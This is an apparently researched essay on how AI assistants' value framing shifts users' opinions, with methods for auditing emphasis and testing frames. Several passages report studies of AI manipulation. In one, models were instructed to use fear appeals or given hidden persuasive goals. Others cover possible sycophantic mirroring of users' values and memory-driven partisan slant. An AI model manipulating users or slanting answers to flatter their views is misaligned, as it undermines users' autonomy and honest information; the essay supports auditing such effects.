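A source's credibility depends partly on the audience. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009) found that the match between the source's identity and the audience's was an important factor, although its experiment with competing frames gave only mixed support for the hypotheses. An assistant has no party membership, so users may accept a frame from it that they would distrust from a rival party. Users who believe that an assistant's developer has a political agenda will presumably treat the assistant like any other partisan.

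Outside the laboratory, people usually hear more than one side. When Sniderman and Theriault gave respondents both the free speech frame and the violence frame, respondents tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. The researchers took this as a sign that earlier experiments had made citizens look more pliable than they are, because those experiments left out the opposing side.

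In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that the effect of competing frames depends on their relative strength. They had people rate frames for strength, then presented the frames in different combinations on two issues, a plan to limit urban growth and a hate group's rally. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other. A strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak frame set against a strong one pushed opinion away from its own side, perhaps because a poor argument makes people think of better ones against it.

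Assistants often present an issue as a balance between two values. The weighting model suggests that this can shift opinion even when both values get equal space, if the answer leaves out a third. Suppose an answer describes the shelter as compassion against cost and gives both equal space. The weights on help and cost might then rise by 0.10 each, to 0.50 and 0.40, while the weight on safety falls to 0.10. The first resident's attitude would double from +0.30 to +0.60 because the answer omitted safety.

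Conversation with other people can cancel a frame's effect too. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson had participants read an article that framed campaign finance reform either as a threat to free speech or as a limit on special interests. Some of them then discussed the issue in small groups. The article's effect persisted when everyone in the group had read the same version and disappeared when the group included readers of both versions. About ten days later, it had faded among the other participants as well.

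Effects don't always fade that fast. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman followed people over time and found that how long effects lasted depended on how people had processed the message. People who formed an opinion while reading kept more of the effect, while those who didn't form one until asked tended to follow the most recent message. So someone who reaches a decision while talking with an assistant should keep more of a frame's effect than someone who is just browsing.

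### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. Framing had negligible effects on behaviour, and its effects on attitudes were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames.

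A more recent study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), found smaller effects. It tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans and compared each with the same control group. Most messages moved attitudes, concern, policy support and political intentions by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects were about as large for Republicans as for Democrats, which counts against the idea that each party needs its own frame. No message reliably increased donations of real money to environmental causes.

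Several things could explain the gap between a medium effect and a few points. Many framing experiments, including the Klan rally studies, compare two opposing frames and so add together the movement in both directions, while the megastudy compared each message with a control. In a registered report, the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the results, so disappointing findings get published too. Researchers who publish in the ordinary way may not publish such findings. The topic also matters. Most Americans have heard the arguments about climate change many times, and a frame they already know can't add much weight to a consideration. An audience may also have heard some frames far more often than others. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* covers 1,039 Norwegian opinion articles over five years and reports a growing emphasis on care and equality over loyalty,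 authority and purity, so another appeal to care would be familiar to readers of those articles.

The megastudy is probably the better guide to how far one message moves opinion on a familiar national issue, because it was large and had a control group. The medium effect may be more accurate for a local question that people haven't thought about, such as a planned shelter, as long as nobody is arguing the other side.

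Even a small average effect, such as 2 readers in 100 changing sides, can decide a close vote if enough voters read the answer. An average can also hide larger shifts in opposite directions. If an answer that stresses safety leads 10 people to support the shelter and 10 to oppose it, the poll result stays the same although 20 people have changed their minds.

### Emphasis or information

All of these estimates are open to the objection that Cacciatore and colleagues raised about messages with different content. For example, a news story that emphasises public order at a Klan rally also shows viewers how many police officers came and how angry the crowd was. A viewer who becomes less tolerant may have given order more weight, or may have learned that the rally was more dangerous than expected. In their 2015 working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Leeper and Slothuus ran experiments to separate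 these two effects and concluded that information changes opinions more than emphasis does.

The weighting model shows why the effect of a frame is easy to confuse with the effect of new information. Suppose the first resident didn't know about the school two streets from the site and had never thought about safety. She would weigh only help and cost, in the same proportion as before, so their weights would be 0.57 and 0.43 and her attitude would be +0.86. When an answer mentions the school, safety enters the sum with a weight of 0.30 and an evaluation of −1, and her attitude falls to +0.30. This drop of 0.56 looks like the effect of a safety frame, but it comes from learning a relevant fact.

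Even Sniderman and Theriault's short question has this problem. The wording about the importance of free speech contains nothing new to respondents, but the wording about the risk of violence implies that violence is likely at this particular rally. Some of the 40-point gap may therefore come from a change in what respondents expected to happen.

If Leeper and Slothuus are right, the three original shelter answers should have nearly the same effect on users, because they contain the same facts. An answer that doesn't mention the 400 people sleeping outdoors should move opinion much more. Reviewers would then do better to look for omissions than to count sentences.

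Nelson, Oxley and Clawson proposed comparing audiences with different levels of political sophistication to test whether framing does more than supply information. New information should most influence people who know little about an issue. A frame that only changes how much weight people give to considerations needs people who already have those considerations in mind, so it should work at least as well on those who know a lot. The researchers' experiment supported the view that framing isn't merely persuasion in the traditional sense. Together, the two lines of work suggest that emphasis has some effect of its own, but that much of the effect attributed to it in the older experiments came from information.

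A clean separation may also be impossible. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. On this view, a speaker who opens with cost tells the listener that someone who knows the subject thinks cost matters most. Sher and McKenzie applied the same reasoning to reworded facts. It would also explain Druckman's results, because a credible source's opinion about what matters is worth more than a tabloid's. With an assistant, the inference can be unsound, as it was for the patient whose hospital required survival rates.

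### What to expect in a private conversation

An assistant's users are unlike the participants in these studies in one important way. They choose the question, and they can keep asking. The evidence from human and news sources still supports some fairly definite predictions. A value frame should have more influence under these conditions:

- The user hears no other side. Nobody in a private chat has read a different version of the answer, so the correction that Druckman and Nelson saw in mixed groups doesn't happen until the user talks to someone else.
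- The user trusts the assistant and sees it as having no stake in the issue.
- The issue is new to the user, and no party has taken a well-known position on it. A local shelter fits this description far better than abortion does.
- The user is nearly undecided and scores the competing considerations far apart, like the first resident.
- The assistant backs the frame with facts. Over several turns, an answer that opens with cost can lead to a follow-up about running costs and then to a comparison with other cities. By the end, the user has a good deal of information about cost and none about the people outdoors, so what began as emphasis has turned into a difference in information.
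- The assistant has picked up the user's own values from the conversation or from memory, and has picked them up correctly.
- The user acts before the effect fades, for instance by having the assistant draft a letter to the council in the same session.

It should have less influence under these:

- The answer includes strong considerations on several sides. Many assistants answer contested questions this way by default, which brings the competition of frames inside a single answer. The protection doesn't extend to values that the answer leaves out.
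- The user has a firm opinion or has heard the arguments before.
- The user is suspicious of the assistant, or asks it for the best case against what it has just written.
- The assistant guesses the user's values from a stereotype, such as party or region. On the results of Reinero and colleagues, a wrong guess could push moderates and conservatives the other way.
- Days or weeks pass before the user has to decide, with other sources in between.
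- The outcome is something costly, such as a donation, and not an answer on a survey.

Repetition and the user's control over the conversation could each increase or limit a frame's influence in a chat. Chong and Druckman found that repeating a weak frame didn't make up for its weakness, but an assistant has a chance to find a stronger one with each new turn. Users can bring in a rival frame by asking "What would the neighbours say?" or strengthen an existing frame about the budget by asking three more questions about it.

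As a starting estimate, one answer that includes all the relevant facts but stresses one value should move average support on a familiar issue by at most a few points out of 100, and the effect should be smaller two weeks later. On an unfamiliar local issue, an answer that also leaves out a major consideration could plausibly move support by 10 points or more. If an experiment with an assistant finds a much larger effect from emphasis alone, a reader should first check whether the answers contained the same facts.

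## Measuring which values an assistant emphasises

An audit shows whether an assistant stresses one value over others. The reviewer asks the assistant the same set of questions many times, labels every answer, and compares the totals with a standard chosen in advance.

An assistant's answer about which values it favours is a poor guide to what it writes, although asking is quicker than analysing its writing. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models state which of Schwartz's ten values an adviser should encourage in a situation, and then write the advice. The match between the stated values and the advice scored 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.3. In three of the four models, the score fell when they were asked to reason step by step first.

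### The audit, step by step

1. Sample real questions. Invented ones tend to be tidier and more political than what people ask. Advice forums, letters to the council and (with permission) chat logs are better sources. Drop the questions that have a plain factual answer. When Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, filtered 700,000 conversations with Claude this way, 44% remained.
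2. Write matched versions from opposing sides. "Why should the city build the shelter?" goes with "Why shouldn't the city build the shelter?" The two should have the same length, tone and background details.
3. Repeat each version several times, in a new conversation each time. Answers vary by chance, and the reviewer needs to know by how much. Use the product that people use. Software can also query a model directly, but that route leaves out the product's own instructions and its memory of the user, as Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).
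4. Label the values in each answer, and note whether the answer presents the shelter as serving or harming each one. The labeller shouldn't know which version of the question produced the answer.
5. Compute the value profile, which is the share of answers that appeal to each value.
6. Compare the profile with a baseline that the reviewer wrote down before asking anything.

Suppose a reviewer has five questions about the shelter, writes a supporter's and an opponent's version of each, and asks the assistant each version ten times. This gives 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 answers.

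| Value | Supporter asks (50 answers) | Opponent asks (50 answers) | All 100 answers | Shelter serves it | Shelter harms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 42 | 30 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Public safety | 20 | 38 | 58 | 14 | 44 |
| Thrift | 38 | 40 | 78 | 12 | 66 |

In the value profile, 72% of answers appeal to compassion, 58% to safety and 78% to thrift. The percentages add up to more than 100% because most answers appeal to more than one value.

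The matched versions help to show where the emphasis comes from. Compassion falls from 84% of answers to 60% when an opponent asks, and safety rises from 40% to 76%, so the assistant is partly following the user. Thrift hardly changes (76% and 80%), so the emphasis on it must come from something common to both versions, such as the model's training, the operator's instructions or the articles the search returns.

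In the last two columns, 96 of the 208 appeals to a value favour the shelter and 112 (54%) count against it.

If all 100 answers were independent, the 78% for thrift would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. But the ten answers to each question resemble each other, so the true margin is wider. With the same budget, the reviewer would learn more by asking 25 questions twice in each version. The profile also ignores length, so it's worth recording the share of sentences devoted to each value.

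### Why the baseline decides what counts as slant

Calling 78% too much thrift requires saying how much would be right. The table compares the same invented profile with four invented baselines and gives the differences in percentage points.

| Baseline (compassion / safety / thrift) | Compassion | Safety | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space (69 / 69 / 69) | +3 | −11 | +9 |
| Public opinion: what residents say matters (55 / 70 / 45) | +17 | −12 | +33 |
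| Expert opinion: reports by housing researchers (85 / 40 / 80) | −13 | +18 | −2 |
| An encyclopedia's article on shelters (70 / 35 / 50) | +2 | +23 | +28 |

The assistant says too little about safety and too much about money by the residents' standard, but too much about safety and the right amount about money by the experts' standard. A critic and a defender of the assistant could therefore both cite this audit's numbers accurately to support their case.

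Every baseline has a weakness. Equal space depends on the list of values, since adding a fourth value changes the fair share of each, and an answer can score better by padding out a weak consideration. Public opinion depends on whether the reviewer asks people on the street, in the city or across the country, and people may be worried about something that isn't true. An encyclopedia reflects its editors and the sources they accept. Experts know what a shelter costs and what happens to crime around it, but they can't work out from that how much a night indoors is worth in money.

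A sensible compromise is to judge the facts in an answer against expert opinion and the emphasis against equal space or public opinion, and to report the result against at least two baselines. If a value gets too much emphasis by one baseline and too little by another, as safety does here, the reviewer has found a disagreement about standards and can't yet call it a slant.

Some audits avoid the need for an outside standard by comparing the assistant's own answers under different conditions, for instance with memory on and off, or when the user is a supporter or an opponent. But this only detects differences between users, so an assistant that gave everyone an answer that emphasised thrift would pass.

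### How value detection works

A person can label 100 answers in about a day. Larger audits need value detection, in which software identifies the values a text appeals to and whether the text presents them as served or harmed.

The oldest method counts words. Researchers draw up a list for each value, perhaps "safe", "threat" and "protect" for security, and score a text by the share of its words that are on the list. Anyone can check the result, but the method ignores context. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "party", which has several meanings, and "freedom of" and "freedom to", which can convey different values.

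A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have already labelled. It gives each new sentence a probability for every value, and the researcher chooses the probability above which a value counts as present. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, raised a classifier's accuracy score from 0.281 to 0.311 just by lowering this cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. Adding word-list counts to the classifier's input brought the score to 0.320, so the old lists still help a little.

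A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. The researcher gives it definitions of the values and asks which ones a text expresses. Some systems divide the task. In *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025), one model names the values and another rates how the text treats each of them, from strong support to strong resistance. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) applies a later version to a few sentences by someone who once wanted to climb the corporate ladder and now cares more about fulfilment. The system labelled the text as mildly resisting achievement and strongly supporting self-direction. A word list would probably have counted the word "success" in the text as support for achievement.

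### How accurate it is

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 sentences in a collection appeal to security. A detector labels 140 sentences as security, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/140, or 29%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 0.33. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

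Yeste and Rosso achieved their best macro-F1 for English, 0.332 over the 19 values of Schwartz's later list, by averaging the probabilities from three classifiers. So this hypothetical detector, which misses 60 true cases and raises 100 false alarms, fairly represents how a good detector performs on single sentences.

The test material came from ValuesML, a corpus of 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Sixty-six specialists marked the passages that express a value and noted whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained, which is the same distinction as served or harmed. The corpus was used in the 2024 round of ValueEval, a public contest in value detection, where entrants could work with the original languages or an English translation. Touché, the contest's organiser, reported in *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) that the best entry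 scored 0.39 and random guessing scored 0.06. The best entry's scores for single values ranged from 0.63 for protecting nature to 0.00 for humility.

Two other scores are much higher. The top entries reached 0.83 at telling attained values from constrained ones, though that task has only two possible answers and assumes someone has already identified the value. Yeste and Rosso got 0.74 for detecting whether a sentence expresses any value, but about half the sentences do, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.67.

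More text and bigger models don't reliably improve value detection. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso gave detectors either a sentence alone or the document around it as well. The extra text raised a small trained classifier's score from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered that of a prompted 72-billion-parameter model from 0.215 to 0.171. Adding a couple of short notes on what each value means and how it differs from neighbouring values helped nearly everywhere, raising scores by 0.013 to 0.030. With those notes, the small classifier reached 0.314 and the best prompted model 0.241.

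Trained classifiers may not stay ahead. They learned from the same corpus that supplied the test sentences, while the prompted models were given no labelled examples and date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better. The two methods also make different mistakes. In the comparison by de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues, the prompted system found 48% of the true cases and a trained classifier found 25%, but only a quarter of the prompted system's labels were right, compared with 40% of the classifier's.

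People don't agree very well on these labels either. Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.486 for the 19 values, 0.546 when they merged those into ten, and 0.371 for the 19 values in the English group. All three figures are below the usual minimum of 0.667, and they cover only passages that both people had marked. More senior specialists then settled the disagreements, so the published labels are more consistent than these figures suggest. Still, when a detector's label differs from the published one, it may match the label that one of the original specialists chose.

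Labelling seems to be easier with broader values and longer texts. Rakshit and colleagues built a labeller called ValueJudge from two prompted models and tested it on 240 examples of assistant-style advice, using Schwartz's original ten values. Its agreement with people was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present and at 0.81 when they also had to say how the text treated them. ValueJudge is therefore usable for totals across many answers, but reviewers shouldn't rely heavily on its label for any single answer.

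### Which errors distort a profile

A detector that makes mistakes at random can still give a decent profile, because a reviewer can correct for a known error rate. Errors are harmful when their rate differs from one value to another. Suppose an assistant appeals to compassion and thrift in 70% of its answers each, and the detector catches 90% of the appeals to compassion but only 50% of those to thrift, with no false alarms. The measured profile is then 63% compassion and 35% thrift, so the assistant seems to neglect thrift even though it appeals to both values equally often.

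To correct this, the reviewer labels a few hundred of the assistant's answers by hand and works out, for each value, how often the detector finds it when it's there (the hit rate) and how often it reports it when it isn't (the false alarm rate). Then:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For thrift, that gives 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 70%. The reviewer has to measure the detector's error rates on the assistant's own answers. ValuesML consists of news and manifestos, and its compilers picked articles that seemed likely to express values, so error rates on it may not apply to a chatbot's paragraphs.

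Comparing matched versions of a question is safer because the same errors affect both versions, but those errors still shrink the measured difference. With a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a real gap of 24 percentage points measures as about 10.

Classifiers can also mistake a topic for a value. Yeste and Rosso describe a sentence in which a commissioner admits that irregular arrivals need better handling. Specialists had labelled it as concern for rules. When the classifier's input included a note on security, it added security as a label, apparently because the subject was migration. An answer about the shelter can likewise mention the school two streets away without appealing to safety. Thrift is even harder to detect, because the nearest of the 19 values is control over resources, and Touché's definition excludes words such as "budget" and "costs" unless cost is an important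 part of the argument. A detector that follows this rule will miss many answers that list the price first and never comment on it.

A mistake about direction distorts the balance more than any other single error, because it moves an appeal from one side to the other. In the worked example, the count is 112 appeals against and 96 in favour, so wrongly marking eight of the 208 as in favour instead of against would produce a tie. Confusing similar values, such as care for friends and care for strangers, matters little if both support the same side, and the reviewer can merge them.

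The judge may also share the assistant's tendencies, particularly if both are the same model. Using judges from different companies reduces that risk, but the judges may disagree with each other. Aldahoul and colleagues' AI judges, for example, agreed only weakly.

### What audits have found

In the largest audit, which covers ordinary use, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude models label 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025. They found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These values describe how an assistant does its job, so a reviewer can learn little from them about what it presents as at stake in a public dispute.

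The part that bears more on framing is how Claude responded to the values users expressed.

| Claude's response | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with user values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the user's values | 42.7% | 66% |
| Acknowledged them neutrally | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframed them | 6.6% | 10% |
| Resisted them | 5.4% | 8% |

In reframing, Claude accepted the user's concern and pointed to another way of looking at it, most typically in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was mostly a response to users who wanted harmful content. Huang and colleagues also counted mirroring, in which Claude and the user express the same value. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted.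 The researchers leave open whether mirroring is a proper response to the user or sycophancy, and they can't determine with their method who brought up the value first.

There is reason for some caution about the labels. Human reviewers judged them accurate 98.8% of the time, but accepting a proposed label is easier than choosing one unaided. Results also differed between prompts in how often users' values were detected. Stated values were detected in 45% of conversations with one prompt, and values for Claude to respond to in 64% with another, perhaps because the latter also counted implied values.

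Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, studied which values models favour when two conflict. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, had GPT-4o name the main value behind each of the two options, and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them. They scored each value by its win rate, with 0.5 as the neutral baseline. Benevolence and connection had the lowest win rate in all three models, which clearly favoured exploration and growth over it. Swapping the order of the options left 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

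The consistency across three companies' models is striking, but the baseline is weak. If people tend to ask strangers about friendships and jobs that they already have good reason to leave, a fair adviser would also choose growth more than half the time. A comparison with human advisers' choices would help settle this. More than half of the dilemmas also came from a single forum, where people seek advice from women. The models also had to pick an option without explanation, whereas a chatbot can set out both sides and still stress one.

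Developers run their own political tests with matched questions. OpenAI described one in October 2025 with about 500 questions on 100 topics, in wordings that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair seeking the same help from the left and from the right. It rated its own Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. In both tests, the developer wrote the standard and a language model did the grading. The tests check whether the two sides get equally good treatment, so they would miss the emphasis on thrift in the worked example.

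None of these tests covers what an assistant remembers about a particular user. The Center for Information Technology Policy tested this on people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of election questions, each twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which setting had produced it.

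The researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off to measure chance variation. Answers with memory on differed from answers with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. The judges saw no substantial difference in tone or sources, and the researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasise.

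These figures are preliminary, and the effect is small. It may be an underestimate, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Because the design compares the assistant only with itself, it can't detect a slant that is the same for every user.

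## Designing a test that isolates the value frame

An audit can show that an assistant appeals to thrift in 78% of its answers about a shelter, but not whether readers care more about thrift afterwards. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested how well the content of a model's messages predicts its influence. They randomly assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, or to read information cards. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

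In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained at least one such tactic, against 8.8% of the second's. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Counting tactics would therefore have been a misleading way to compare their influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, though the model may have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting. To measure influence, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants and compare what they think afterwards.

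### Six chatbots with the same facts

An assistant told to argue for the shelter will usually argue from a particular value, so users see the frame and the argument together. To separate them, the researcher can build six chatbots, one for each combination of three frames and two instructions.

| Value frame | No instruction to argue | Instruction to argue for the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the facts and answers questions | Argues for it without stressing one value |
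| Compassion | Presents the issue as how the city treats people with nowhere to go | Argues that a decent city would build it |
| Thrift | Presents the issue as what the city gets for its money | Argues that it is good value |

All three arguing chatbots take the same side, so the side can't explain a difference between the compassion and thrift versions. The arguments should also be about equally strong, or the value with the better argument will seem more powerful. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used a language model to judge beforehand whether its frames were distinct, how strong each was, and whether those ratings were stable. Human raters would be better here, since what matters is how strong people find the arguments.

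Every chatbot gets the same sheet of, say, twelve facts. It has to mention all twelve by the sixth turn and decline to add others. A chatbot that argues from thrift can support the shelter only if the sheet includes some saving, such as the money the city now spends on ambulance calls for people sleeping outdoors. The other chatbots then have to mention that saving too. The two unframed chatbots should present the facts in random order, because a fixed order would emphasise some facts over others.

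Live conversations will drift even with these rules, so the researcher has to count the facts in the logs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a method that counts each distinct factual claim once and varies the amount of detail separately from how confident the answer sounds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, counted the checkable claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims for the shelter would add about 3 points, as much as many value frames achieve.

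A seventh group only reads the fact sheet, without a conversation. The choice of comparison group determines what an experiment can show. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the comparison group read a fixed AI-written answer to the same dilemma, so the difference between groups was the effect of conversing with an AI beyond that of reading its advice. The cards that Akbulut and colleagues used favoured one side, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, had its control group chat with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, which controls for the time spent and for being in a study. A researcher with enough money should include a group that has an unrelated chat as well as the group that reads the fact sheet.

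The only unsteered chatbot is the one given neither a value frame nor an instruction to argue. To test a product that people already use, the researcher would add it, unmodified, as another group.

### What to measure, and when

The weighting model suggests three sets of questions:

- Factual beliefs, such as how many people the shelter would house and whether crime nearby would rise.
- Weights. Participants divide 100 points among the considerations according to how much each one counts, and rate the shelter on each.
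- Attitude, measured with several questions about the shelter, including whether a smaller one would be acceptable.

The factual questions are necessary even when every chatbot gives the same facts. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people who learn one thing about a situation also revise their beliefs about other parts of it. For instance, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is. Similarly, a resident who hears that the shelter is about value for money may infer that the project is likely to go over budget.

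Participants should answer all three sets before the conversation, straight after it, and some weeks later. The early questions could bias the results, because someone who has just assigned points to safety will have safety in mind during the chat. But if researchers ask what people value only afterwards, the chatbot may already have changed the answer. Blackwell et al. describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of bias. One remedy is to ask the early questions in a separate survey several days before, as Guess and Coppock (2018) did in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Another is to ask only a random half of the participants about weights beforehand and check whether the two halves respond differently.

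The test would be better if it also measured a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and reports almost no relation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a relation, but the result gives no reason to assume that a change in attitude will show up in behaviour.

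Participants who guess the purpose of the study may give the answers they think the researchers want, but this is probably a smaller problem than it seems. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the experimenters were looking for. This didn't change the results. Those were online surveys, though, and a conversation may give participants more cues to react to.

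### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Framed chatbots that don't argue change weights and attitudes, while factual beliefs stay the same | The value frame has an effect of its own |
| Those chatbots change factual beliefs and attitudes, but not weights | Users inferred new facts from the frame |
| All three arguing chatbots change attitudes about equally, and the rest don't | Arguing matters, and the choice of value doesn't |
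| A frame changes attitudes only when the chatbot also argues | The value makes an argument more effective but does little alone |
| Weights change, but the average attitude doesn't | Users may have moved in opposite directions |
| All six chatbots differ from the fact sheet by the same amount | Talking about the shelter changes opinion, whatever the frame |
| The change disappears within weeks | The frame matters mainly for decisions people make soon after the chat |

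As in the Klan rally experiments, the first pattern wouldn't prove that the new weights caused the new attitude. A stricter test uses each person's ratings from the early survey to predict which way their attitude should shift when thrift gains weight. If the predictions are correct, the weighting model is a good explanation even when the average attitude doesn't change.

### How many people it takes

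Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a comparison of two group averages, that requires

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested memorising the rule with 15.7 rounded up to 16.

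| Effect (d) | On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 | People per group | Seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 points | about 98 | about 690 |
| 0.14 | 3.5 points | about 800 | about 5,600 |

Detecting an effect about a third as large takes about eight times as many people. Since this experiment holds the facts fixed, it is safer to plan for the smaller effect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect (*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, 2026).

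A yes-or-no question requires more participants than a scale. Under Naqvi and colleagues' formula for proportions, detecting a rise in support from 50% to 65% takes 167 people per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350. Adjusting for answers to the early survey cuts the required number by about half if early and late attitudes correlate at 0.7.

Testing whether a frame works better when the chatbot argues takes many more participants, because it means comparing two differences. An extra effect half the size of the original one needs eight times as many people per group. Even with enough people, the result can be hard to interpret. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that when the extra effect is smaller than the separate effects of the frame and the argument, it may reflect only how people use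 the answer scale. Someone already at 90 out of 100, for example, has little room to go higher.

### The defence-spending experiment

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether value framing alone can change a policy preference. They recruited 514 US adults online in July and September 2024 and analysed responses from 336 of them. Participants rated their preference for US defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and then rated it again.

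| Chatbot | People | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.444 | 1.136 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.252 | 1.135 |
| Increase | 116 | +0.181 | 1.100 |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave F = 8.93 and p < 0.001. The researchers then compared the chatbots in pairs.

| Comparison | Difference in mean change | 95% interval | p |
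|---|---|---|---|
| Increase against Decrease | 0.626 | 0.264 to 0.987 | 0.0002 |
| Increase against Neutral | 0.433 | 0.091 to 0.775 | 0.009 |
| Decrease against Neutral | −0.192 | −0.550 to 0.165 | 0.41 |

Wise and colleagues' test found a significant difference from the neutral chatbot only for the Increase chatbot, although they conclude that both persuasive chatbots produced significant shifts compared with the neutral one. They also point out that only the Decrease group's ratings changed significantly from before to after, but the neutral group's fall narrowly missed the same threshold (p = 0.007, against a cut-off of 0.005). Every participant had a conversation, so it is unclear whether the neutral chatbot lowered preferences or people would have given lower ratings the second time anyway.

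The Decrease chatbot may still have had a small effect. Its difference from neutral is about 0.17 standard deviations, which would take around 550 people per group to detect. With their group sizes, Wise and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 or more.

The chatbots' instructions are a bigger problem than the numbers. Both persuasive chatbots were told to "persuasively convince the user", while the neutral one was told to avoid persuading. The persuasive chatbots were also told to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, one by encouraging lower deficits and the other by supporting essential spending. The paper elsewhere describes a pacifist frame, but no prompt mentions pacifism. So the Increase and Decrease chatbots argued for different sides but were told to use the same value. Unlike the six-chatbot design, the study had no chatbot that stressed a value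 without arguing and none that argued without a prescribed value, so it can't show that framing alone was enough.

The study didn't hold the facts constant either. Wise and colleagues say that the chatbots gave the same accurate information, but the prompts contain no list of facts, and each conversation developed differently. They report that some liberals came to favour more spending after learning from the Increase chatbot about the military's role in infrastructure and technology, so the information itself may have persuaded them.

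Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, and the three groups didn't differ significantly on any of them. This is weak evidence against a change in values. If the persuasive chatbots had made people more fiscally conservative in general, some of those ratings should have changed too, though the study could easily have missed small changes.

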